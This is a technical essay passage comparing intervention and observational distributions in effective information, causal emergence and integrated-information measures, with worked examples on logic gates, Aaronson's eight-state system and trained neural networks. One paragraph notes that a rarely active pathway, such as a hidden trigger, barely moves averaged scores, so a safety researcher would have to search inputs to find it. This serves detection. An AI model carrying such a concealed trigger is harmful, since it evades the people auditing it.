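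Janzing and colleagues' measure has the same property. They cut a connection by replacing the value the receiving unit gets with a random one, drawn with the sending unit's usual frequencies. They compute the relative entropy between the original distribution and the new one, which measures in bits how much the cut changes the system's behaviour. The table applies the measure to the earlier XOR, AND and copying gates, whose inputs always agree and are on half the time.

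| Connection to the gate | Mutual information between that unit and the output in use | Strength when cut |
|---|---|---|
| The unit that the copying gate copies | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A unit that the copying gate ignores | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One of two inputs to XOR | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One of ten inputs to AND | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

The ignored unit shows why single-unit questions require intervention, because it correlates perfectly with the output but has no effect on it. The drawback of intervening appears in the XOR row, where the connection scores a full bit even though the gate's output never changes in normal use. In every row, half the trials give the gate a combination of inputs that never occurs in normal use, although each input value appears at its natural frequency.

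If the experimenter instead treats the two XOR inputs as one cause, the mutual-information postulate gives 0 bits. The same set of postulates therefore assigns no strength to the layer but 1 bit to one connection within it. These results are consistent because the first measures whether the layer affects the output in use, while the second measures whether one unit could affect it with the other held fixed.

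EI is meant to score the layer as a whole, but it sets each unit independently, as if the question were about single units. A randomised experiment doesn't require independent settings. With the ten-input AND gate, an experimenter could toss one coin to decide whether to switch all ten units on or all ten off. This experiment is properly randomised, uses only natural patterns, and gives a score of 1 bit. If the experimenter instead tosses a separate coin for each unit, 99.8% of the patterns are off-manifold and the score is close to zero.

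The one real use of separate coins is to divide a layer's effect among its connections, which Marrow and colleagues also want to do. This division fails if the units move together. Under the single coin, each of the ten inputs to the copying gate shares 1 bit with the output, so the connections add up to 10 bits when the layer transmits only 1. Independence prevents this overcounting. That justifies independent noise for the breakdown by connection, but an experimenter could still measure the layer's total with natural patterns.

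### Counterfactuals and the Queen of England

Suppose a friend promises to water a plant, never does, and the plant dies. The friend's failure caused the death because the plant would have lived if the friend had watered it. Comolatti and Hoel use this example to argue against using the observational distribution, because if the friend never waters plants, the data contain no case of the friend watering one to compare with. Two later works build this point into their definitions. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) requires that the distribution over causes not rest solely on observation, and *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) describes this distribution as "purposefully not the observed distribution".

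But the Queen of England could have watered the plant too. Comolatti and Hoel concede that equal weighting makes her visit as likely as the friend's, so the friend's failure no longer looks necessary for the plant's death. Suppose ten people, including the friend and the Queen, each water the plant half the time, independently. If the friend waters it, the plant lives. If the friend doesn't, it dies only when the other nine also fail to water it, so the friend's failure raises the probability of death only from 0 to 1 in 512.

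This case has the same structure as the ten-input AND gate, with death as the output and ten absences as the inputs. Nine of the ten people were never going to come, so the friend's absence decided the outcome. Uniform weighting makes this strong cause look weak because it unrealistically treats each of the other nine as equally likely to come or stay away.

Comolatti and Hoel answer that a sensible model already excludes the Queen. For their main figures, they also prefer a local intervention distribution, which gives equal weight to all states within a set number of changes from the actual one. With three binary units in state 001 and one change allowed, the distribution covers 001, 101, 011 and 000. This rules out remote states, but a nearby state can still be unnatural. If ten units always agree, only one of the 11 patterns within one change of "all on" ever occurs, which is "all on"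 itself.

The counterfactual argument also doesn't require equal weights. It shows that the intervention distribution must include alternatives to what happened, and any distribution that gives them some probability does that. *Causal Emergence 2.0* describes the choice as identifying the "viable" counterfactuals, then makes every state of the system equally likely. Every state of a set of logic gates may be viable, but many activation patterns in a layer of a trained network are not, because earlier layers rule them out.

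Unlike the plant's history, recordings of a neural network do provide counterfactuals. When the network processes one image, the patterns that other images produce are counterfactual for that run. Activation patching inserts one of them to test what would have happened otherwise. The recordings leave out only the patterns that no recorded image produces. Some of those patterns matter, but the fact that they did not occur is not enough to tell us which ones.

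### Inputs that nobody has seen

Marrow and colleagues have a reason to measure causal strength independently of which states occur, because a network must also handle inputs from outside its training set. They argue that explaining how a network generalises means looking for what stays the same across all data sets. They contrast effective information (EI) with the information bottleneck approach, which analyses a network through mutual information on a given data set.

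As the Iris network showed, though, unseen inputs justify including reachable patterns but not unreachable ones. Suppose a first layer copies one input bit into two units. In one network, an XOR gate reads the two units. In another, a unit that is always off replaces the XOR gate. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, so they generalise identically. Yet the second layer's EI is 1 bit in the first network and zero in the other. A difference in EI that comes entirely from unreachable patterns therefore has no bearing on generalisation.

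A score can also be independent of data without covering the whole box of activation patterns. Which patterns are reachable depends on the earlier layers' weights and on which inputs the network accepts, not on any data set. An experimenter could feed random noise into the network and let the earlier layers turn it into activation patterns, all of them reachable. The resulting score would depend on the weights of several layers instead of one, but it would be just as independent of the data as EI.

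Reachability would still be a poor guide to generalisation. If an experimenter draws each of the 784 pixels of a full-sized MNIST image uniformly between 0 and 1, the average brightness is almost always between 0.47 and 0.53, whereas an image of a handwritten digit is mostly black. Generalisation usually means success on new digits, perhaps from a different source, and these don't look like random noise. Reachability therefore rules out patterns that can't matter, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining patterns do.

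Unreachable patterns can matter if the earlier layers will change. Marrow and colleagues track EI during training, when every update to the early weights alters the set of reachable patterns. The layer's response to a pattern that is unreachable now could therefore affect the output a thousand updates later. The same applies when someone steers the network, edits its weights or attaches the layer to a different model. This seems the best argument for looking beyond what the present network can produce. But only the patterns that a realistic change would produce are relevant, and in a wide layer these are unlikely to fill the box evenly.

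### Mechanism and dynamics

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, write that using a system's recorded distribution in place of the maximum-entropy one gives a measure "not of mechanism, but of dynamics". A measure of mechanism covers what a system would do from any state, while a measure of dynamics covers what it does in the states it visits. Mediano et al. chose recorded distributions because of the practical problem with unbounded variables described earlier, and they warn against treating the results as approximations to a measure of mechanism.

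A referee made the same distinction in the published peer review of Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's theory. The referee saw nothing wrong with uniform interventions but thought they limited the theory to cases where one cares about a mechanism's intrinsic nature, not the activity the system displays.

Philosophers of biology reached a similar distinction while arguing about genes. Biologists single out DNA among the many factors that affect which proteins a cell makes. James Woodward proposed that DNA controls the result more finely than the other factors, and he counted all the states a cause could take. C. K. Waters argued in 2007 that biologists often care about actual difference-makers, the causes whose variation explains the variation in a real population.

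In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber (2017) describes how Griffiths and colleagues measured causal specificity in bits, with a fruit-fly gene called DSCAM as one example. Cells can splice (cut and rejoin) the gene's RNA copy in 38,016 ways, each giving a different protein, so splicing scores $\log_2 38{,}016$, or 15.2 bits. The neurons in one fly's brain all carry the same version of the gene, so DNA scores zero. If the calculation included mutations that could occur but haven't, DNA would no longer score zero.

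Weber points out that even this calculation doesn't fully reflect actual variation, because it treats all the splice variants as equally common. If a few variants dominate, as is likely, the true figure is lower than the calculated one. The two figures differed in the same way in the neural network example when units used some of their bins more often than others.

Weber proposes counting relevant potential variation, meaning the values that biologically normal interventions could produce. Such an intervention must have a non-negligible chance of arising naturally, and it must leave the rest of the organism working normally. He rejects counting only actual variation because it depends so heavily on the population that systematic comparison across contexts becomes difficult. He also rejects counting every possibility, because that would include what he calls "mad" ones, such as an intervention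 that rewrites the genetic code after each step in building a protein.

In a network, the first condition excludes unreachable patterns and patterns that only static would produce. The second excludes setting one unit to a value that clashes with all the others. Griffiths and colleagues object that relevance also depends on the timescale. This applies to networks too, because fewer patterns could occur during one run of a finished network than over the rest of its training. Weber and his opponents agree that the same criterion must apply to every cause being compared, which rules out scoring one layer of a network on reachable patterns and another on the whole box.

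Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, gives a reason to doubt that any one of these distributions must be right. EI comes from the interventionist tradition, which he regards as an account of causal explanation more than of causal powers. People give explanations to answer questions, and different questions about a trained network require considering different alternatives.

| Question | Patterns that bear on it | Suitable method |
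|---|---|---|
| How much does this layer transmit when the network runs on its data? | Those in the data, at their natural frequencies | Mutual information in use |
| How will it respond to new inputs of a similar kind? | Those that such inputs produce | The same measure on fresh inputs |
| Which unit is responsible for an effect? | Natural patterns with one unit changed | Interventions on single units |
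| What could some input make the layer do? | All reachable patterns | A search through possible inputs |
| What could the layer do if the earlier layers changed? | Those that the changed layers might produce, or the whole box if nothing is known about the change | Channel capacity or EI |

The question "How strongly does one layer drive the next?" could refer to either the first or the last row. The first row is the more natural reading for a finished network with fixed weights, because the earlier layers are part of the network and already limit the inputs a layer can receive. EI answers the question in the last row, and only for someone who has no information about which changes are likely.

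Finding out what some input could make a layer do requires a search over inputs, because an average can hide the answer whatever distribution is used. Suppose a pathway switches on a normally silent output unit for one pattern in a million. This adds about 0.00002 bits to the mutual information, whether the patterns come from noise or from data. A safety researcher looking for a hidden trigger would not notice such a small contribution to the score, and would have to find an input that switches the unit on.

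## Whether causal emergence survives a change of intervention distribution

Causal emergence occurs when a macroscale, which merges a system's states into groups, has higher effective information (EI) than the detailed microscale. Each EI calculation uses a uniform distribution over the states at its own scale. But a distribution that is uniform over the groups is usually not uniform over their members, so the two EI scores can be based on different intervention distributions.

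### Aaronson's eight-state system

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017), in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, showed how much depends on this. In his example, states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads back to itself. If an experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, the result is state 1 in 7/8 of the trials and state 8 in the rest. Every setting has a certain result, so EI is simply the entropy of the results:

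$$EI = \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} + \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 = 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

We can merge states 1 to 7 into a macrostate A and call state 8 macrostate B. Each macrostate always leads to itself, so setting the system to A and B equally often gives 1 bit, which is 0.46 bits more than the finer description gives.

Aaronson calls this a normalization trick. The uniform distribution over eight states puts the system in A with probability 7/8, and if the macroscale experiment uses the same probability, its score falls back to 0.54 bits. Conversely, the eight-state description scores 1 bit if the experimenter chooses A half the time and then picks one of its seven states at random, which gives each of those states a probability of 1/14 and state 8 a probability of 1/2.

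| How often the system starts in state 8 | Information with eight states | Information with two macrostates |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 of the time | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/2 of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions have the same score in each row. The apparent gain comes from comparing the eight-state score in the first row with the macrostate score in the second. The second row also shows that the eight-state description already has a channel capacity of 1 bit. Hoel's 2017 paper presents causal emergence as a macroscale making fuller use of a system's capacity. In this example, the fuller use comes from better input probabilities for the same eight states.

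### The data processing inequality

In other systems the macroscale can score lower than the microscale under a shared distribution, but it can never score higher. Let $X$ be the present microstate and $X'$ the next one, and let $M$ and $M'$ be the groups they belong to. Since $X$ determines $M$,

$$I(X;X') = I(M;X') + I(X;X'|M)$$

The last term is the extra information that the exact state gives about the next state once we know its group. It can't be negative, so $I(X;X')$ is at least $I(M;X')$. Merging the results as well can only lose more information, which gives

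$$I(X;X') \ge I(M;M')$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing one variable cannot add information about another. Aaronson's explanation is that anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, but not the reverse.

The inequality assumes that all four variables come from the same experiment. It still limits Hoel's comparison, because every macroscale experiment has to put the system into some microstate. The macroscale score therefore can't exceed the information the microscale carries under the same distribution, which in turn can't exceed the microscale's capacity $C$. So, for any grouping of states,

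$$EI_{macro} - EI_{micro} \le C - EI_{micro}$$

In Aaronson's system the right-hand side is 0.46 bits, which is exactly the gain.

### Hoel's reply

Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective that a shared distribution brings microscopic detail into macroscopic experiments. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, an experimenter would have to weight "up" and "down" by the atoms that make up each position. Experimenters don't weight interventions this way. In a randomised trial of a cancer treatment, for example, researchers assign patients to treatments without weighting each treatment by the many microstates that correspond to it.

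This is a good objection to weighting macrostates by the number of their members. If a million states, rather than seven, led to state 1, the macroscale score would fall almost to zero, although A and B would behave as before. But the experimenter can also give A and B a probability of one half each and spread that probability over each one's members, as in the second row of the table. The macroscale then keeps its full bit, and calculating it doesn't require counting atoms. Hoel objects to this too, because it treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale. But each intervention still sets one exact microstate, and only the probabilities have changed.

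Hoel's comparison also depends on the number of microstates. If state 8 is described in more detail, as seven states that all lead to the first of them, the detailed description has 14 states, half leading to each result. Its EI is then 1 bit, which equals the unchanged macroscale score, so the causal emergence disappears.

In another of Hoel's examples, the macroscale leaves out one of four elements. Hoel says that Aaronson's fair comparison would leave the same element out of the microscale, which would then no longer be the microscale. But Aaronson's comparison doesn't require this, because an experimenter can set all four elements at random and ignore the omitted one when calculating the macroscale score. The other three are then uniformly distributed at both scales.

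Hoel concludes that Aaronson must either give up comparing scales or accept that causal emergence is possible. The eight-state example supports the modest claim that a 50/50 trial of A and B is more informative than an equal trial of all eight states. This could help someone design an experiment, but it doesn't mean A and B have any influence that the eight states lack. Hoel also concedes that nobody has proved that EI is the unique or best measure of causation, and he considers this a stronger criticism than Aaronson's.

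### Groups whose members have different effects

Eberhardt and Lee object to how causal emergence theory handles interventions on a group. Their example is total cholesterol, which includes HDL and LDL. HDL lowers the risk of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of raising total cholesterol is ambiguous. Hoel's method resolves the ambiguity by averaging over the ways of carrying out the intervention, but it weights them equally, and nothing in the system justifies equal weights.

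A search for the highest EI can select a group whose members have opposite effects. One referee doubted that this matters, since merging such members should lower the score, but it doesn't always. For example, we can add a ninth state to Aaronson's system that leads to state 1 or state 8 with equal probability. Treating the ninth state as a third macrostate gives 0.67 bits, but merging it with states 1 to 7 gives 0.83 bits, because the experimenter then chooses it in only one trial in 16. The search would therefore select the merged group, which hides the ninth state's different behavior.

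Eberhardt and Lee's other objection is that abstraction (merging states) and marginalisation (skipping the steps between an earlier state and a later one) do not commute. In a three-state example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to itself. The abstraction merges states 1 and 2 into A and relabels state 3 as B.

- If we take two steps first and then merge, A always leads to B, because both of its members reach state 3.
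- If we merge first, A leads to B half the time at each step, so the probability of reaching B within two steps is only 3/4.

The second answer is wrong because averaging restores equal weights after the first step. A system still in A at that point must be in state 2, since nothing leads to state 1. In a neural network, the steps would be layers, so a researcher who described each layer coarsely and then chained the descriptions could get the wrong account of the whole network.

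Eberhardt and Lee attribute these problems to the averaging and to a maximum-entropy distribution that is "extraneous to the system under investigation". *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) handles ambiguous interventions by specifying how likely each detailed version is. A researcher can then measure how far the coarse model's predictions are from those of the detailed model.

### A dozen measures under three distributions

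Comolatti and Hoel tested whether causal emergence depends entirely on EI and the uniform distribution by changing both. They used about a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Their main model has 16 states in two groups of eight, which form the macrostates ON and OFF. Every state leads to the opposite group, so the macrostates always alternate. Within the groups, they varied how random each state's effects were and how much the effects of different states overlapped.

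Comolatti and Hoel calculated each measure under uniform, observational and local intervention distributions. They report some cases of causal emergence for every measure except EI averaged over all transitions under the observational distribution. That average is ordinary mutual information, which they don't regard as a measure of causation. In their 2022 preprint, they add that single transitions still showed emergence under that distribution.

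The data processing inequality predicts this exception and implies a second, which they don't mention. Because the two groups are the same size, a uniform distribution over the 16 states already gives each macrostate half the weight, so averaged EI can't show emergence in this model under that distribution either. Emergence would require groups of unequal size, such as the 13 and 3 states in their asymmetric version. If every state in that version leads to a random member of the opposite group, EI is 0.70 bits at the microscale and 1 bit at the macroscale.

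The other measures avoid the inequality because they don't measure the total information that a description carries. The philosopher Ellery Eells, for example, proposed subtracting the probability of an effect without the cause from its probability with the cause. Suppose each of the 16 states leads at random to one of the eight states in the opposite group. A particular result then has a probability of 0.125 after a given state in the group opposite it and an average probability of 0.058 after the other 15 states, so the score is 0.07. At the macroscale, ON always leads to OFF and OFF never leads to OFF, so the score is 1.

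The distributions here are compatible, and both descriptions carry exactly 1 bit. The macroscale scores higher because predicting the next group is easier than predicting one of its eight members. Someone who knows the microstate can predict the group just as well.

The results for single transitions have a similar explanation. Suppose each state has its own most likely successor, which follows 65% of the time, while each of the other seven opposite states follows 5% of the time. The likely transition scores 3.38 bits and each unlikely one −0.32, for a probability-weighted average of 2.08. The macroscale scores 1 bit, so the unlikely transitions show a gain of 1.32 bits at the macroscale, while the system as a whole loses 1.08.

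Comolatti and Hoel are right that macroscales can score higher on many measures, and that this doesn't always require incompatible distributions. But the higher scores don't show that a macroscale carries causal information missing from the microscale.

### The 2025 revision

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Now published*, Hoel acknowledged that the original theory had not convinced everyone, particularly because of its reliance on EI. *Causal Emergence 2.0* therefore uses a different score, determinism minus degeneracy. This drops the factor for the number of states, so the new score is

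$$\frac{EI}{\log_2 n}$$

or EI as a fraction of its maximum. Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution but argues that causal emergence no longer depends on it.

The main example is a system of eight states in two closed blocks of four. At first, each state is equally likely to lead to any of the four states in its own block. Hoel then gradually increases the probability that a state leads back to itself until it always does. The macroscale treats each block as one state. Both scales use the observed distribution, so each block's weight at the macroscale is the sum of its states' weights at the microscale.

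| Probability that a state leads to itself | EI, eight states | EI, two blocks | New score, eight states | New score, two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5/8 | 1.45 bits | 1 bit | 0.48 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |

No row shows emergence under the old theory, but the new one gives a gain of 0.67 in the first row, which shrinks to zero across the rows. Both descriptions in the first row carry the same 1 bit. The gain arises only because the new score divides that bit by 3 at the microscale and by 1 at the macroscale.

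The system in the first row is equivalent to a two-position switch that never moves and a four-valued variable that changes at random at every step. The new score penalises the detailed description for including the random variable. This is reasonable if the aim is to find a description with little uncertainty, but it also means that anyone could create causal emergence by adding irrelevant noise to the description of a reliable switch. A 256-position dial also now scores the same as a two-position switch, which removes something Hoel had earlier counted as a virtue of EI.

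In this example, the claim of robustness holds for the existence of a gain but not for its size, which depends on the distribution. The system never moves between the blocks, so the observed frequencies depend on where it starts. The gain is 0.67 if it starts in each block half the time, 0.31 if it starts in one block 90% of the time, and zero if it always starts in the same block. In Aaronson's system, the new score rises from 0.18 to 1 under separate uniform distributions, but only to 0.54 under a shared one.

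*Engineering Emergence*, which Abel Jansma and Hoel published in October 2025, extends the revised theory from a single sequence of scales to all possible groupings of a system's states. A system with eight states has 4,140 such groupings. Jansma and Hoel score each grouping only by its gain over the best-scoring of the finer groupings beneath it. They use a uniform intervention distribution at every scale and cite the earlier papers for robustness to that choice, but they don't test other distributions. Their largest systems have 40 states.

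They also drop a check from *Causal Emergence 2.0* that discarded any macroscale whose behaviour over time didn't match the microscale's. They report that the check made no significant difference to their results. But it would have rejected the ambiguous group in the nine-state example, so dropping it leaves the theory more exposed to Eberhardt and Lee's objection. Hoel says in *I figured out how to engineer emergence* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the new version negates older criticisms. The new version answers the charge that every gain comes from incompatible distributions, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

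### Causal emergence in a trained network

Hoel suggests in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that the revised theory could help researchers analyse deep neural networks at several scales. Unused activation patterns make such an analysis risky. The inputs of the earlier ten-input AND gate always agree in normal use. Suppose a second gate has the same inputs but switches on only when they are not all the same. For each gate, the macroscale merges all input patterns that give the same output.

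| Gate | EI, 1,024 patterns | EI, two macrostates | Information in use, at either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| On if all ten inputs are on | 0.011 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| On if the inputs are not all the same | 0.020 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both gates show causal emergence of almost one bit, but the second transmits no information in normal use because its inputs never differ. A search for the grouping with the highest EI would therefore identify "the inputs differ" as an important macroscopic variable, even though its value never changes when the network runs on its data.

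The revised score has a different weakness, because its divisor depends on how finely the experimenter bins the activations. The MNIST network's two hidden layers have six units each, so with 8 bins per unit, the maximum EI is 18 bits. Suppose the second layer's pattern revealed only which of five equally common digits the first layer represented, which is 2.32 bits of information. The detailed description would score 0.13 and a description with five macrostates would score 1. With 64 bins per unit, the maximum would be 36 bits and the detailed score would fall to 0.06. Causal emergence would grow from 0.87 to 0.94 without any change to the network or the information it transmits.

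A claim of causal emergence in a trained network therefore needs to specify the intervention distribution at each scale and the number of states used to compute each score. The most useful check is to repeat the comparison with a single distribution over activation patterns, merging those patterns to get the macroscale distribution. The coarser description then can't carry more information than the detailed one, but the comparison shows how much it keeps. For the AND gate in use, two macrostates keep the whole bit, which is a good reason to describe the gate with them even without causal emergence.

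## Using the observational distribution instead

The simplest alternative to effective information (EI) still uses the mutual information between two layers but takes the frequencies from data. An experimenter runs the network on a data set, records the pattern $X$ in one layer and the pattern $Y$ in the next, and computes $I(X;Y)$ from how often each pair occurs. For a whole layer of a plain feedforward network, this information is already causal by the earlier argument about common causes, so the experimenter doesn't need to inject noise.

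Using the data also removes some arbitrary choices. Take the earlier linear unit, $y = wx + \varepsilon$, and suppose that the recorded inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$. Then

$$I(x;y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{w^2s^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The spread of the data, $s$, replaces the length $L$ that the experimenter had to pick. The choice of axes also matters less. Mediano and colleagues note that mutual information stays the same when a one-to-one function relabels either variable. Rotating the residual stream therefore doesn't change the information between whole layers, unless the experimenter then bins the new axes.

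### Barrett and Seth's substitution

Barrett and Seth's *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* (2011) made this substitution in integrated information theory. They started from a version of Φ that measures how much information a system's present state gives about its previous state, beyond what the parts give separately. That version assumes every previous state was equally likely.

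Barrett and Seth's objections to that assumption were mostly practical. They cited the problem of unbounded values, described earlier, and a problem with systems that have memory. If the next state depends on several past ones, an experimenter who sets the present state must also decide what to do about the earlier states. The experimenter could randomise them, set them to zero or let a model fill them in, and Barrett and Seth saw no obvious way to choose. Also, experimenters in biology can usually only watch a system move from state to state.

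Their measure, $\Phi_E$, uses the recorded distribution throughout. Let $X_t$ be the state of the system at time $t$, and split the system into two parts, $M^1$ and $M^2$. For a time lag $\tau$, they compute

$$\varphi = I(X_{t-\tau};X_t) - I(M^1_{t-\tau};M^1_t) - I(M^2_{t-\tau};M^2_t)$$

Confusingly, they call $\varphi$ "effective information", although it is a whole-minus-parts difference. To find the split where the system is least integrated, they divide each split's $\varphi$ by the entropy of its less variable part and take the split with the smallest result. Without this division, they would nearly always select a split that separates a single unit from the rest. $\Phi_E$ is the value of $\varphi$ at the chosen split, before the division.

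If the states are Gaussian, each term requires only covariance matrices:

$$I(X;Y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\det\Sigma(X)}{\det\Sigma(X|Y)}, \qquad \Sigma(X|Y) = \Sigma(X) - \Sigma(X,Y)\,\Sigma(Y)^{-1}\,\Sigma(Y,X)$$

Here $\Sigma(X)$ describes how the units vary together, $\Sigma(X,Y)$ how the two states vary together, and $\Sigma(X|Y)$ the variation in $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. For data that aren't Gaussian, the same formula measures how well a linear regression on the present state predicts the past one. When Barrett and Seth replaced Gaussian noise with exponential noise in their simulations, the scores hardly changed.

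Using the observational distribution made Φ computable from ordinary recordings, as long as their statistics stay steady over time. It also meant that Φ measured what a system does rather than what it could do. Barrett and Seth suggest that this distinction blurs over long recordings of systems that eventually visit all their states. I don't think it does, because rare states still count for little in the average, even if the recording is long enough to reveal how the system responds to them.

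They also excluded deterministic systems, which have no source of probabilities without noise or intervention. This matters less for a trained feedforward network, where the probabilities come from the data.

Barrett and Seth scored the same simulated networks both ways. Each network had eight linear units with Gaussian noise. The scores are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Network | Recorded distribution | Maximum-entropy distribution |
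|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| One-way ring | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Two-way ring | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Optimised for high $\Phi_E$, fixed connection strengths | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Optimised for high $\Phi_E$, variable connection strengths | 0.297 | 0.265 |

Most pairs are close. Barrett and Seth attribute the one large gap to the search for a split. In that network, two very different splits had almost equal normalised scores, 0.0421 and 0.0424, and changing the distribution changed which one was lower.

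The close agreement is weak evidence about trained networks. Barrett and Seth had to take each unit's variance from the system's normal activity to get a maximum-entropy distribution, so the two columns differ only in whether the units are correlated. The networks are also linear, so no unusual pattern can activate a pathway that is normally inactive.

### Parts that share information

The parts of a system start out independent under a uniform distribution, but they usually don't in recorded activity, so subtracting their separate contributions removes the same information more than once. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016) show this in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* with two units, each of which receives 0.4 times its own previous value and 0.4 times the other's, plus noise. The example varies the correlation between the two units' noise. The Gaussian formula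 gives the following values in bits.

| Noise correlation | Information in the whole | Sum for the two units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.124 |
| 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.777 | −0.040 |
| 0.4 | 0.737 | 0.944 | −0.207 |
| 1 | 0.737 | 1.474 | −0.737 |

The connections are the same in every row. In the last row the units are identical, so the sum counts everything twice.

Barrett and Seth had also proposed a second version, which compares the uncertainty that remains about the past instead of the information gained about it. The two versions are equivalent under a uniform distribution but not under a recorded one. Unlike the first, the second can't be negative, but it can be positive when there is nothing to measure. For example, it gives 1.2 bits for Oizumi and colleagues' two units when they have no connections at all and their noise has a correlation of 0.9. Both faults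 also appeared in recordings from the surface of a monkey's brain.

Oizumi and colleagues' own measure avoids both problems. It measures how much information someone would lose by decoding the past state from the present one as if the parts were independent. This loss is never negative and never exceeds the information in the whole.

### Emergence in recorded activity

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses recorded activity to redefine causal emergence. Its writers object that Hoel's approach can count transitions that a system never makes. But they couldn't just compare mutual information at two scales under the recorded distribution, because under the data processing inequality the coarser scale can never have more.

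They therefore compare a macroscopic feature with the system's units taken one at a time. Let $V_t$ be a feature computed from the system's state, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and let $X^i_t$ be the state of unit $i$. Their criterion is

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X^i_t;V_{t+1})$$

If Ψ is positive, the feature provides more information about its own future than the total obtained by adding up what each unit provides separately. Suppose three units take random values of 0 or 1 at each step, but the parity of their sum (whether it is odd or even) never changes. If $V$ is this parity, Ψ is 1 bit, because no single unit provides any information about the next parity. The three units together also predict the parity perfectly, so emergence in this sense doesn't mean that the feature carries information missing from the units as a group.

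Rosas and colleagues found positive values of Ψ in several simulated and real systems. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, they let moving shapes collide and used the types of shape present as $V$, which gave a Ψ of 0.58. In a simulated flock of ten birds, Ψ was positive only when the birds avoided each other moderately. With no avoidance, the flock's centre was easy to predict, but the predictive information from the individual birds added up to more than that from the centre itself.

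A negative Ψ is therefore inconclusive. Suppose three units always hold the same value, which stays fixed within each run and is 0 or 1 equally often across runs. The shared value carries 1 bit about its own future, but each unit carries that same bit, so Ψ is $1 - 3 = -2$ bits. With 500 such units, Ψ would be −499 bits.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, give a way to interpret the negative values. They divide the sum of the single-unit terms by the information in the complete pattern:

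$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X^i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average number of units from which someone could read a given piece of the information. The three identical units have an $\bar r$ of 3, and the parity example has an $\bar r$ of 0. Since $V_t$ can't predict more than the complete pattern does, Ψ can be positive only if $\bar r$ is below 1. Most large networks with overlapping units will not meet that condition, whether or not they also have joint effects.

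*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) adds the repeated information back in stages. The simplest correction adds the information shared by all $n$ units $n-1$ times, which raises the score of the three identical units from −2 to 0. Further corrections account for information shared by smaller groups, but they take more computation. They also require a definition of shared information, and there are several competing ones.

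### A trained network of 500 units

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied Ψ to a network that predicts the next step of a time series. They projected data from three-variable systems, most of them chaotic, into ten dimensions and fed it to a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random connections. A trainable linear layer, the bottleneck, compresses the reservoir's activity, and a linear readout makes the prediction. For $V$, they took the three directions in which the bottleneck's activity varied most.

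Their follow-up, *Invariance before structure* (2026), repeated the experiment with a ten-unit bottleneck and control runs. Even with a correction for information shared by pairs of reservoir units, Ψ stayed negative throughout training, so Rajpal and Goodman interpret only its changes. Ψ fell until about the tenth pass through the training data and rose for the remaining ninety, while the prediction error fell steadily. In the control runs, they shuffled the target in time or took it from another sequence. Ψ still fell at first but didn't recover, so the later rise seems to depend on learning how the series changes over time.

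By the end, networks with the true target had gained about 115 nats more than the controls. Hardly any of this difference can come from $V$ predicting itself better, because three independent Gaussian variables would each have to predict their own next value to about sixteen decimal places to carry 115 nats. Most of it must come from the terms for the reservoir units, which implies that single units carried more information about the future of $V$ in the control runs.

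In the earlier study, networks generalised better when $V$ predicted its own future well. For a given level of self-prediction, they also generalised better when single units predicted $V$'s future poorly. These are correlations across trained networks, and Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

Rosas and colleagues designed Ψ to work with either observed or intervened data. On observed data, they use "causal" in the Granger sense, which means able to predict. A unit with no outgoing connections can't affect $V$, but it could still help predict it, because all 500 reservoir units receive the same input, including those that feed the bottleneck.

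### What the recordings leave out

Marrow and colleagues object that mutual information computed from data changes with the data. Suppose an output layer identifies five digits perfectly. On a data set with equal numbers of each digit, it carries 2.32 bits about the previous layer. If 90% of the images are zeros and the other four digits share the rest equally, it carries 0.67 bits, with the same weights. Rajpal and Goodman met this problem in chaotic systems, where the information terms varied so much between systems that the terms had to be normalised by each system's predictability. The trend in Ψ also depends on how often they sample the series.

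A score should change with the data when the question is how a layer is used, but this dependence is harder to defend when the goal is to attribute a change to a particular layer. If an experimenter freezes one layer and trains the layers before it, the frozen layer's score can rise or fall because its inputs change, whereas its EI would stay the same.

A system at rest scores zero, as the marble in the tray did. Take a unit that follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t + \varepsilon_t$ with Gaussian noise. Once its statistics settle, its present value carries

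$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-a^2}$$

bits about the next. With $a = 0.5$ this is 0.21 bits, however small the noise. If the noise disappears entirely, the unit settles at 0 and the score drops to zero, the same as for a unit with no connection to its own past. In a feedforward network the equivalent is a unit that never switches on for any recorded input. The recordings can't show whether it is useless or waiting for an input that the data lack.

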